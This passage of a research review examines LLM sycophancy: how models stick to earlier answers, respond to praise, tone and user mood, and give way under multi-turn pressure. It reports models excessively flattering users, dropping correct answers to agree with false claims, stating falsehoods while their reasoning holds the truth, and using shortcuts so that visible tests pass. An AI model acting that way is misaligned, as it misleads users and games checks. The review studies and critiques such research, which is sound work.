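Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma kept its visible answers by copying them without considering the question again. They asked it which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it could do perfectly. In one condition, they always replaced its first answer in the transcript with the wrong one. Gemma rejected the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time but changed its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time, so it must have been processing the question as well as the earlier answer.

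The experiment rules out blind copying, but not a weaker tendency to copy. Gemma kept about a quarter of the planted errors, averaged over the different kinds of advice, even though it could do the task perfectly. A visible answer could have more influence on questions where Gemma was less sure, such as the latitude questions.

Another possible explanation is that text in the context outweighs knowledge stored in the weights. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities with meaningless four-letter names and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the evidence and the earlier answer were both in the context. The bias remained, with Gemma changing 33.2% of its earlier answers when they were hidden and 17.2% when they were visible.

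When the prompt credited the visible answer to another model, the bias disappeared, and Gemma changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias arises because the model tends to stay consistent with its own choices, as people do. They cite an experiment in which people first judged the general direction of moving dots, then gave more precise estimates that leaned towards their first judgement.

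However, besides changing the authorship, this prompt described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which may itself have been a reason to trust the answer less. A cleaner test would give the same information about accuracy in both versions.

### A newer test with planted answers

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) ran the closest newer test in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, using six open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and presented each of the four options as the answer, either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. They then asked the model how confident it was in that answer. They measured confidence as P(True), as a percentage, and as a phrase from "very low" to "very high".

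| Measure of confidence | Extra confidence in the model's "own" answer, average of six open models | Extra confidence, GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Chosen phrase | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

The size of the bias varied considerably. In Llama 3.1 70B, it was 11 points when measured by P(True) but less than 3 by the other measures. The bias also appeared in mathematics, in questions about common misconceptions and in questions without listed options, although Qwen3 30B showed very little of it in mathematics.

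The researchers planted all four options as the models' "own" answers, so most of these answers were wrong and the models had not chosen them. Placing an answer in the model's turn was enough to raise confidence in it. The models' confidence in the four options should have added up to 100%, but it added up to 198% to 315% when the answers were in the model's turn and 135% to 243% when they were in the user's message.

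The prompts for the two placements also differed in wording. In one version of the percentage test, for example, the researchers asked how likely "your answer" was to be correct, while in the other they asked about "the answer". Some of the bias may therefore come from the word "your", which many compliments also contain.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues argue that sycophancy can't be the main cause, because a sycophantic model should be more confident in an answer from the user. But the user's message listed the answer without endorsing it. The experiment also included no advice, objections or second attempts, so it extends Kumaran's finding about confidence to newer models but not the finding that models stick to their answers.

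Much of the overconfidence arises before a conversation begins. Training the models to follow instructions widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 13.1 percentage points. Presenting the questions in chat format added another 2.7 points.

### Anchoring on numbers and conclusions

Anchoring can also come from a value the model did not produce. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases in invented management decisions. One version of the anchoring test asked only what share of a resource to allocate, for example to advertising a new telephone service. The other version first asked whether the model intended to allocate more than a particular percentage, such as 87%.

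The average bias score was 0.39, where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum. Individual models ranged from −0.05 to 0.67, with GPT-4o at 0.60. Most models' answers moved towards the number, even though it was random and nobody had recommended it. A compliment that repeats a figure could therefore influence later estimates even if the praise itself has no effect.

Malberg and colleagues also wrote conclusions into their prompts. One prompt gave three pieces of evidence that option A was better, stated that A was clearly better, and then gave three pieces of evidence for B. GPT-4o leaned towards whichever option came first, with a score of 0.33. Another test described a proposal as the model's own and listed arguments against it. Telling GPT-4o that it had already decided on the proposal made no difference on average to how many of the arguments it called relevant.

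The models also showed no overall preference for the status quo. When the researchers labelled one option as the status quo, the models leaned towards the alternative on average, and GPT-4o scored −0.43.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, used items from the same collection to test three models for anchoring, sunk-cost bias, base-rate neglect and status quo bias. Averaged across these biases, answers shifted by only 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale. The paper gives no separate baseline figure for anchoring. Warning the models about such biases in the prompt made their judgements slightly worse.

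In both studies, the anchors and conclusions were part of the question, so the experiments show how suggestible models are rather than how firmly they stick to an answer they gave in an earlier turn.

### When models keep investing in a bad decision

Escalation of commitment means continuing a failing course of action because of what one has already put into it. In the classic experiment, people gave the most money to a failing project when they had chosen it themselves. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapted that experiment for OpenAI's o4-mini.

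The model, playing a financial executive, invested $10 million in one of two company divisions. It then read that the division had done either well or badly over the next five years. Next, it split another $20 million between the two divisions. In the comparison condition, a predecessor had made the first investment. The table shows how much of the new money went to the division that got the first investment.

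| Who made the first investment | After good results | After bad results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | $14.41 million | $4.65 million |
| A predecessor | $14.19 million | $5.18 million |

The model moved most of the money away from failing divisions, and slightly more when the failed choice had been its own, so it did not escalate. This is the fairest of the escalation tests because the model had made the first decision itself and the prompt reminded it of that decision.

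Malberg and colleagues found only a weak effect with a simpler method. They told a model that either it or someone else had made a decision, gave evidence against the decision, and asked whether the model intended to change it. GPT-4o scored 0.12. It had not made any such decision, so the test depended on the model accepting the prompt's account.

Barkett and colleagues did find strong escalation in two other experiments. In one, two copies of the model discussed a failing investment over three rounds of messages. They kept backing it in 99.2% of cases when they were equal partners, and in 46.2% when one only advised the other. Equal partners might talk each other into a bad plan by approving each other's ideas, which would resemble the effect of praise. But the researchers didn't vary or measure approval in the messages.

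The published figures for this experiment are also inconsistent. The reported average share of money for one division is 0.462 in one group and 0.992 in the other, but 0.487 overall. Because the groups are almost equal in size, the overall average should be about 0.73. The comparison needs to be repeated before it can support a conclusion about agreement between models.

In the other experiment, the model played a finance executive who had championed one division for over twenty years. The division was now failing, and the executive owned stock options tied to it, was going through a divorce, and had a child's college fees to pay. The model gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. But the experiment had no comparison group without these pressures, and the stock options gave the character a financial reason to support the division. The result shows that a model can act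 out commitment when its role calls for it, which is different from being attached to its own earlier answer.

These results probably differ from Kumaran's because of the evidence against the first choice. Gemma kept every visible answer when the advice was blank but abandoned many when the advice opposed them. O4-mini moved its money after clear news that its investment had failed. In both cases, the earlier choice had much less influence once the model had a reason to reconsider.

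### Errors that later answers build on

Often nothing in a conversation tells the model that its answer was wrong, so it can build later answers on the error. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that in tasks with many simple steps, errors in a model's own history made further errors more likely, an effect called self-conditioning. Showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns improved its results significantly. This worked because each step needed only recent information, which isn't true of every conversation. Asking models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

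*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes the same line of work in more detail. Versions of Qwen3 with 4 to 32 billion parameters looked up values and kept a running total. The effect did not depend on model size, but it disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. Reasoning may not remove every form of over-commitment, however. In Kumaran's experiment, the reasoning model o1-preview changed its earlier answer much less often when it could see that answer than when the answer was hidden.

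Models can also commit to an answer before they have enough information. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, by Huang and colleagues, describes an experiment by Laban and colleagues on mathematical word problems. All 15 models did substantially worse when users revealed the details of a problem over several turns than when the models received the whole problem at once. Laban and colleagues attribute this mainly to models making assumptions about the missing details and attempting a final answer too early. The result may not carry over directly to ordinary chats, because the users were simulated and revealed parts of a fixed problem.

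Huang and colleagues took real conversations about subjects such as coding, science and creative writing, and had four models, including GPT-5.2, write new replies given different amounts of the history. GPT-5 judged which replies were better. Replacing each earlier assistant reply with a one-sentence summary often led to better answers than keeping the full text. It also made the new replies about 25% shorter, partly because the models went over earlier replies less. Replacing the earlier replies with a placeholder lowered quality only modestly.

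One reason is that many later messages don't depend on the earlier conversation. Huang and colleagues classified 36.4% as largely self-contained. A question about why a second port declined might be one of these, since the model could answer it without seeing its earlier explanation about silting. The researchers did not separate conversations by whether users had praised the earlier replies, so their results concern the earlier text itself.

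Poor results may not make a model more cautious either. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a two-year study of successive versions of several chatbots. The study's lead author, Cash, said the chatbots tended, if anything, to become more overconfident even after doing badly on a task.

### What praise could still add

Models can over-commit to their earlier answers without being praised. In Kumaran's study, models became overconfident after blank advice. In Sanz-Guerrero's, they were more confident in answers that researchers had placed in their turn. Errors in a model's history also led to more errors without any approval from a user. If a model repeats the silting explanation after a compliment, its own earlier answer is a more likely cause than the compliment.

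Praise could still make the problem worse in situations these experiments did not cover. The ceiling on confidence matters most when a model is already confident and answers the same question again. An uncertain answer, such as a tentative explanation of why a port declined, would be a better test because confidence has more room to rise.

Praise might also protect an answer from later criticism. When the models could see their first answers, opposing advice overturned 39% of Gemma's and 84% of GPT-4o's, so there is plenty of room for praise to reduce those rates. An experimenter could put either a compliment or a neutral "OK" between the first answer and the opposing advice, then compare how often the model keeps its answer. If it kept praised answers more often, the compliment would have strengthened its commitment even though its confidence had seemed unable to rise.

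## Experiments with compliments, encouragement and tone

The experiments described so far used bare agreement or advice from another model, so they couldn't show what a compliment adds. *How Human Is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026) tested this more directly. People praised GPT-4o for a draft it had just written and then asked for a better one. The drafts improved more after praise than after a neutral request, but they also improved more after anger.

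### Praising GPT-4o for a draft

The researchers recruited 200 people in the United States who supervised others at work. Each took the role of a public relations officer at a toy company whose product had led to health complaints, and asked GPT-4o for a public statement of about 400 words. They then asked for improvements in two more messages. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to praise the model in those messages (by encouraging it to feel proud of its answer), blame it (by telling it to feel ashamed), express anger, or keep a neutral tone. Participants wrote their own messages after reading a definition and an example of the emotion. Four raters scored how much the drafts had improved, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (substantially).

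| Tone of the request | Average improvement | Difference from neutral | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Praise | 3.70 | +0.86 | Yes |
| Anger | 3.53 | +0.69 | Yes |
| Blame | 3.32 | +0.48 | No |
| Neutral | 2.84 | | |

Bernays and colleagues emphasise praise, but the gap between praise and anger is only 0.17 points, which could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. The neutral group stands out more than the praise group. An automatic emotion classifier also found that the more neutral a participant's messages were, the less the drafts tended to improve, although the correlation was weak (−0.21).

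Emotional messages may have worked better because they contained more guidance. Someone pretending to be angry about a draft has a reason to explain what is wrong with it, and someone praising it may mention which parts to keep. The result held when the researchers controlled for message length, but two messages of the same length can contain very different amounts of guidance. A cleaner test would use the same request for improvement each time and add one sentence of praise, anger or neutral filler.

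The praised drafts improved most, the opposite of what we would expect if praise made GPT-4o change its first draft less. But every participant explicitly asked for changes, and a press statement has no correct answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the model would do with a praised factual claim that nobody asked it to revise, which is what matters for the silting example.

### How reliable the result is

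The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 148 people but analysed only 131. They excluded two participants for failing an attention check and 64 for not asking GPT-4o for the right kind of statement. Those exclusions should have left 134 people, and the paper doesn't explain the missing three. It also doesn't give the number of exclusions in each group, so readers can't tell whether the groups were still comparable after the study lost a third of its sample.

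The 131 people gave 268 ratings, about two each. Two ratings from the same person are likely to be similar, so they contain less information than two ratings from different people. The test for an overall difference between the groups seems to allow for this, and its result was significant. However, the comparisons between pairs of groups appear to treat all 268 ratings as independent. In the worst case, where each person's ratings were identical, the test statistic for praise would fall from 3.28 to about 2.3, below the 2.6 or so needed for significance.

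The raters didn't know which group a draft came from. But research assistants also checked whether participants had expressed the assigned emotion, and anyone who did both jobs could easily have worked out the group. The reported limit of 800 tokens (short pieces of text) per session, for input and output combined, is also puzzling. A 400-word draft takes roughly 500 tokens, so a first draft and two full revisions would not fit. Either the limit worked differently from how it was reported or the model had to cut its drafts short.

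In a second task, participants asked GPT-4o whether a company should warn its customers, which might cause it to collapse and eliminate 200 jobs, or stay silent and put the public at risk. Participants again expressed their assigned emotion over two messages. GPT-4o then scored its own answers for their emphasis on public safety and on the company's interests, without seeing which group they came from.

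Praise had no significant effect on either score. Bernays and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that the model emphasised ethical principles more strongly when people praised it. They also misdescribe the other results in their abstract, where they link anger to less concern for the company and blame to more concern for the public. In the tests, anger lowered the emphasis on the public (2.65, compared with 3.36 in the neutral group), and blame lowered the emphasis on the company (1.08, compared with 1.78).

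Even these two differences are doubtful, because the overall tests across the four groups narrowly missed significance. One of the figures is also impossible as described. Scores between 1 and 5 that average 1.08 can't have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.99, because the maximum is about 0.57.

The experiment also measured how the exchange affected users. Participants who had blamed GPT-4o later wrote more negative emails to an imaginary subordinate than those who had praised it, with average scores of 2.21 and 1.38 on a five-point scale.

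### Encouragement after a failed attempt

*Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026) also varied the user's reaction to a first answer, but with prepared messages. A very small version of Qwen 3.5, with 0.8 billion parameters, received four programming tasks whose rules made a correct solution impossible, such as finding the largest number in any list without looking through it. After the first attempt, the user reported the test results and added one of eight messages. Usman ran 20 conversations with each message.

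The encouraging message began "You are doing well with a genuinely tricky constraint" and advised the model to stay careful and honest. The model then acknowledged that the constraint was impossible in 4 of 20 conversations, compared with 7 of 20 after a calm message. A difference of three conversations could easily be chance, particularly because Usman detected acknowledgements by searching for words such as "impossible". The messages also don't isolate the effect of praise, because the encouraging one asked for honesty and the calm one stated that the constraint could not be satisfied.

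The clearest change came from a message that explicitly allowed a shortcut as long as the visible tests passed. The model used the language of shortcuts in 11 of 20 conversations after this message and in none after encouragement. As in Tran's quiz experiment, the information in the user's message seems to have mattered more than the attitude. In Usman's "approval" condition, the model is told that senior leaders are watching, but the message doesn't express approval of anything.

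### Politeness and flattery before a question

Most studies of tone put the emotional wording before the first question, when the model has not yet given an answer for the user to approve. These studies can show whether friendly or hostile wording affects accuracy, but not whether a user's approval of an answer makes the model less likely to change it later.

In the best-known experiment, GPT-4o was more accurate when prompts were ruder. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) tested the model on 50 multiple-choice questions with openings that ranged from "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" to "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Accuracy rose steadily from 80.8% with very polite openings to 84.8% with very rude ones.

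That gap is two questions out of 50. The researchers ran each set ten times, so their tests show that the difference was consistent on these questions, but not that it would appear on others. They used ChatGPT to write both the questions and the answer key. Every prompt also began by telling the model to forget the session so far, so the experiment did not test how an earlier exchange affects a later one.

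The advantage of rude prompts almost disappeared when Dobariya and Kumar (2026) repeated the test for a follow-up paper, also called *Mind Your Tone*. On the same 50 questions, GPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite openings and 82.6% with very rude ones. Dobariya and Kumar then tested four models on 570 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and added two more extreme openings, one threatening and one flattering. The flattering opening praised the model, for example by calling it "the smartest and most knowledgeable one I have known" and saying it was never wrong.

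| Model | No opening | Very polite | Very rude | Flattering | Threatening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 80.3% | 78.0% | 78.1% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 72.6% | 67.0% | 60.5% | 64.2% |

The flattering opening, which praises the model, significantly lowered the accuracy of the two small models, by more than ten percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. That drop is the largest harmful effect of a compliment in any of these experiments, although the compliment was about the model in general and came before the question.

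Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone might put a model into different modes of reasoning, but they acknowledge that this is speculation. Threats also lowered accuracy in both of these models, so friendliness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Long, irrelevant text before a question may distract a small model. An equally long opening about something neutral, such as the weather, would help test this.

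*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout with some of the same openings on about 1,450 questions in six subjects. The models usually did slightly worse with very rude wording than with neutral or very polite wording, but only 4 of the 54 comparisons for individual subjects were significant. Chance alone would produce about three, and the researchers did not correct for this. The largest significant gap was 3.2 points, in Llama's answers on philosophy. Also in philosophy, GPT-4o mini was 2.1 points less accurate with very polite wording than with neutral wording.

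Such differences can be erratic. Dobariya and Kumar describe a 2024 study by Yin and colleagues that tested GPT-4 with eight levels of politeness. GPT-4's lowest score, 73.9%, and its highest, 79.1%, came from neighbouring levels.

Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, added expressions of joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity to factual questions for GPT-4o mini. They write that accuracy changed by less than 2% in every category, but in their table it rose from 91% to 93% with encouragement written by people, a relative increase of 2.2%. With encouragement written by GPT-4o mini, it rose by half a percentage point. Accuracy without any emotional addition ranged from 89% to 93% across the comparisons, so the baseline varied by more than the apparent effect of encouragement.

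Patel and colleagues also asked the model for feedback on arguments, mathematical solutions and poems. GPT-4o mini then judged whether the feedback was more positive with the emotional addition or without it, with a score of 0.5 meaning no difference.

| Type of work | Encouragement written by people | Encouragement written by GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arguments | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Mathematics | 0.48 | 0.73 |
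| Poems | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The researchers conclude that positive emotion makes the model more sycophantic. For encouragement, that conclusion depends on the messages GPT-4o mini wrote. When people wrote the messages, the feedback on poems became less positive. Because the same model wrote many of the messages, answered them and judged the answers, the result may partly reflect how it responds to its own style.

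### Whether models return warmth

A model might respond to a compliment with a friendlier answer even if its accuracy stays the same. *Do language models accommodate their users?* tested a related behavior, whether models match the other speaker's style, by having 16 models each take over one speaker's part in existing dialogues. The models' replies were generally closer to the previous message in length and in their use of common words, such as pronouns, than randomly chosen replies were.

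Training models to follow instructions usually reduced this matching, but the trained models repeated proper nouns from the other speaker's message more than people did. A compliment that names a person or place could therefore make that name more likely to appear in the reply, even if the approval itself has no effect. The study didn't measure warmth or enthusiasm, so it can't show whether a model returns a compliment.

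Models often praise users who haven't praised them, which makes it harder to tell when a model is returning a user's warmth. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer and colleagues compared the praise in each reply with the amount the user's contribution deserved, given its quality and the user's expected ability. For example, a five-year-old deserves more praise than an engineer for getting an easy sum right. By this measure, praise was excessive in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

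The amount of praise depended only weakly on merit. When the researchers sorted GPT-5.4's replies into ten groups by how much praise the user deserved, the deserved amount rose nearly 200-fold from the lowest group to the highest, but the amount given rose only about fourfold. Excessive praise was also far more common where there was no clear right answer. It appeared in 53.9% of GPT-5.4's replies about moral reasoning. Claude's rate was 41.9% for moral reasoning and 1.3% for economics questions.

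The explanation for the port's decline is open to interpretation, so a model might well call the user's follow-up question insightful after a compliment, but it might do the same after "OK". Vennemeyer and colleagues' measure would suit an experiment comparing the compliment with "OK". They also found that adding "What do you think?" to a user's message raised GPT-5.4's rate of excessive praise from 7.1% to 15.2%. A compliment followed by a request for an opinion would therefore need to be compared with a message that makes the same request without the compliment.

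### How a user's mood changes a judgement

There is stronger evidence that a user's emotional state softens a model's criticism. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They asked seven models to comment on the actions of "the narrator", then presented the same post as a message from the user. When a model had criticised the narrator, it made no such criticism of the user in between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of cases.

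Part of that difference may come from the prompts, since the first version asked for a comment on the narrator's actions and the second contained only the post. The effect of mood is easier to interpret because the researchers kept the user's message the same and added only a description of how the user had been feeling. The share of criticisms that disappeared rose by an average of 12.9 percentage points when the user was lonely, 10.3 when distressed and 7.8 when joyful. The increases were largest in Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 17 to 25 points.

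Joy had the smallest average effect, so the result doesn't suggest that cheerful users get the most lenient treatment. Every mood softened the judgements, and the comparison condition included no personal remark about the user, so some of the effect may come from including any such remark. A comparison with a neutral remark, such as "the user has been busy lately", would show how much the emotion itself contributes.

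The study tested models on 400 posts expressing unpopular opinions. When a model had partly agreed with an opinion in its independent evaluation, a user's positive mood tended to move it towards either full agreement or no clear position, while a negative mood mostly moved it towards no clear position. If a compliment makes a user seem happy, it might lead to slightly more agreement with that user's opinions. But the users in this study had described their own lives and views, and hadn't expressed approval of anything the model had written.

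### Praise and emotion inside a model

If warmth and agreement relied on the same internal process, a compliment that made a model friendlier might also make it more willing to accept a false claim. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found evidence against such a shared process. A model's activity at any point in a text can be recorded as a long list of numbers, called a vector. The researchers compared the vectors, h, for replies that did and did not show a particular behaviour:

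w = average of h with the behaviour − average of h without it

The difference, w, is a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to the behaviour. The researchers calculated directions for correct agreement with a user, agreement with a false claim (such as 18 − 12 = 5) and excessive praise of the user. They used only questions that the model could answer correctly when nobody suggested an answer.

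They then measured how closely the directions were aligned, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The alignment between the two kinds of agreement was about 0.99 in the early layers but fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. The alignment between praise and each kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 throughout.

Adding a multiple of the direction for one behaviour to the model's internal activity while it wrote mainly changed that behaviour. For example, strengthening the praise direction in Qwen3-30B produced more flattery but left its agreement with users almost unchanged. Smaller Llama and Qwen models showed similar results. People also seem to distinguish flattery from agreement. In the studies behind *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), ratings of chatbots separated into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People tended to view obsequiousness negatively and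 excitement positively.

All this concerns praise that the model gives, not praise it receives. But it does mean that experimenters should measure warmth and agreement separately, because a model that answers a compliment with "I'm so glad that helped!" hasn't necessarily become more confident about the silting.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied how a model represents emotion on both sides of a conversation. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions, then used the model's internal activity on those stories to find the direction in that activity that corresponded to each emotion. Changing the activity along these directions altered the model's behaviour, including how often it was sycophantic. The researchers stress that this doesn't mean the model feels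 anything.

Claude represented the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion with two almost unrelated sets of directions. In one conversation, a user wrote with great excitement about talking to an AI. The "happy" direction was active during both the user's message and Claude's reply, but "calm" was active only during the reply, and "proud" mainly during the reply. Claude responded warmly without simply copying the user's state.

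In another example, a user called the model the most intelligent and wise AI they had ever met, "basically perfect", and asked how it took this. An early version of the model, before its training as an assistant was complete, replied that it was flattered but not perfect. The finished version disagreed with the compliment and said that such praise made it "a bit uncomfortable". Compared with the early version, it had lower activity along the directions for "happy" and "jubilant" and higher activity along those for "uneasy" and "troubled". This is a single exaggerated prompt, so ordinary praise for a specific answer might have a different effect.

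The emotion directions mostly tracked what was relevant to the text the model was about to write. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state attached to a particular character and didn't find convincing evidence of one. If that holds for praise, a compliment wouldn't put the model in a good mood that carries over to the question about the second port. The model could still draw on the compliment when it processes the earlier text again, so the compliment's influence should depend on how relevant it is to the new question.

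## What tests of sustained user pressure say about praise

Praise might have little effect after one answer but more when repeated over ten. Researchers have studied repeated messages mainly with simulated users who object or insist on something false, while the concern about praise is that the model will keep an answer it should change. These tests are still relevant because they show how models respond to a user's stance over a long conversation.

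### The first multi-turn tests

In *TRUTH DECAY*, Liu, Akalin and colleagues (2025) asked three small models multiple-choice questions and then sent one, three or seven follow-up messages. The messages gave feedback favouring wrong answers, asked whether the model was sure, cited other people's opinions, or stated an answer as fact. Llama 3.1 8B got 29.3% of questions right after one feedback message and 5.1% after seven. The questions had ten options, so guessing would have given about 10%. The lower score suggests the messages drove the model away from right answers rather than just confusing it.

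The researchers did not compare these messages with neutral ones. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a repeated message that was closer to neutral, "Think again." Over ten turns, that message lowered GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy on mathematics questions from 30.3% to 24.6% at its worst point. "You are wrong" lowered it from 31.5% to 19.1%. The drop without an explicit objection was therefore almost half as large as the drop with one, although picking the worst of ten turns exaggerates both.

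### Counting when a model gives way

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduces SYCON Bench, a benchmark that keeps the question fixed and scripts the user's messages over five turns. In its debates, the researchers assign the model a position, and the user answers every reply with the same message, which begins "I do not agree with your argument" and gives no reasons. GPT-4o judges whether each reply still defends the position.

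Number the model's replies from 0, and let y(t) be 1 if reply t keeps the expected position and 0 if it doesn't. The benchmark averages two measures over many conversations:

- Turn of Flip is the first t for which y(t) = 0.
- Number of Flips is how many times y(t) differs from y(t − 1).

Suppose the model defends the silting explanation and the user objects four times. The model keeps the explanation after the first objection, blames a war after the second, returns to silting after the third, and blames the war again after the fourth. The values of y are 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. The Turn of Flip is 2 and the Number of Flips is 3.

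Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, added a measure called Resistance, the share of conversations in which the model has not yet changed its first answer:

Resistance(t) = conversations with a Turn of Flip greater than t ÷ all conversations

A conversation in which the model never changes its answer has a Turn of Flip of 5. Suppose that in three more port conversations, the model first changes its answer after the first objection in one, after the fourth in another, and never in the last. Including the earlier conversation, the four Turns of Flip are 2, 1, 4 and 5, and their average is 3.

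| | After objection 1 | After objection 2 | After objection 3 | After objection 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations without a change so far | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Resistance | 75% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The average Turn of Flip always equals 1 plus the sum of the Resistance values, here 1 + 0.75 + 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.25. Resistance therefore contains the same information and also shows which messages made the model flip. But it ignores recoveries, so the first conversation counts as lost from the second objection onwards, even though the model returned to silting.

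If the user said "That's convincing" in place of each of the four objections, and the model repeated the silting explanation every time, its Turn of Flip would be 5, its Number of Flips 0 and its Resistance 100%. Those are the best possible scores, and the model would get them even if the explanation were false and its confidence had risen with every compliment.

Scores also depend on the kind of pressure. In the debates run by Hong and colleagues, GPT-4o had an average Turn of Flip of 4.67. When the user defended a stereotype with personal stories, statistics and similar arguments, its score was 1.23.

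### Medical questions under pressure

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, tested five openly available models on 500 medical questions, each paired with a plausible false claim. The user either put the claim in the question or raised it after the model had answered correctly. Over 1.2 million trials, the models gave sycophantic answers in 6.99% of the multi-turn conversations and 2.53% of the single-turn ones. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 0.41% and 0.81%. That model also judged the answers, including its own, although its verdicts agreed closely with those of two human raters.

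The multi-turn figure measures how often models abandoned a correct answer, while the single-turn figure measures how often they endorsed a false claim without having taken a position. The difference between 6.99% and 2.53% therefore does not show how much an earlier answer adds to sycophancy. The multi-turn conversations also contained only one challenge, so they provide little evidence about sustained pressure.

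Kim and colleagues used four challenges, starting with mild confusion and ending with open scepticism. They tested ten models on 897 diagnostic cases and 1,000 research questions with "yes", "no" or "maybe" answers.

| Model | Kept its diagnosis after one message | Kept its diagnosis after four | Kept its research answer after four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.9% | 94.2% | 38.5% |
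| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 83.3% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.6% | 38.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.1% | 16.1% | 15.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its diagnosis more than half the time after the first message, which only expressed confusion or asked for clarification. The researchers count any change as sycophantic, so their figures include cases where the model corrected a mistake.

On the research questions, GPT-5 kept 31.6% of its wrong answers through all four messages but only 11.6% of its right ones. Liu and colleagues found that Claude Haiku, by contrast, changed wrong answers far more often than right ones. The difference may come from the answer "maybe", which models in the medical study tended to choose and keep. A hedged answer is easy to defend against any objection, even when it is wrong. If most of the wrong answers GPT-5 kept were hedged, they would not resemble a confident false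 explanation that a user had praised.

### Up to 25 turns of disagreement

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed script with a second model that plays a mistaken user and adapts each message to the tested model's previous reply. The conversation ends after 25 turns, or earlier if the tested model asserts the false belief as a general truth, which the researchers call collapse. They used 100 questions containing a false fact and 100 containing a stereotype.

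| Model | False facts: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The false-fact figures include 2 to 8 questions per model where the first answer already lacked the correct fact. Claude Sonnet 5 was one of the models tested, but it also played the user and judged the replies, which could have affected its own results.

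These totals can only rise with length, because a collapse ends the conversation. The collapse rate among the surviving conversations is more informative, and it falls. Of the 58 false-fact conversations in which Claude Sonnet 5 held out for five turns, 20 ended in collapse by turn 10. Of the 30 in which it held out for 15 turns, 4 ended in collapse by turn 25. The model probably collapsed first on the questions where it was easiest to sway. Repeating the correct answer may also have made it more likely to keep that answer, which would fit the earlier experiments in which models stuck to an answer they could see. The study can't separate these explanations, and it had no neutral 25-turn conversations for comparison.

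Many collapses happened while the correct fact was still in the model's written reasoning. In one example, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. At turn 12, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan for a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. Depending on the model and type of question, the correct position appeared in the reasoning in 50% to 89% of the collapses that Tang and colleagues could examine. A wrong statement in a reply doesn't always mean that the model has lost the right answer. An experiment on praise should check whether a compliment changes the reasoning or only the reply.

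### When a second turn reduced sycophancy

In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) asked five models about images such as clocks, tissue samples and mathematical figures. They kept only questions that a model could answer correctly without pressure. The user then asserted a wrong answer, either with the question or in a second turn, when the model could see its earlier reasoning and answer. The table shows how often the model adopted the wrong answer, averaged over five kinds of pressure.

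| Model | Wrong answer stated with the question | Wrong answer stated in a second turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.9% | 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6% | 54.5% |
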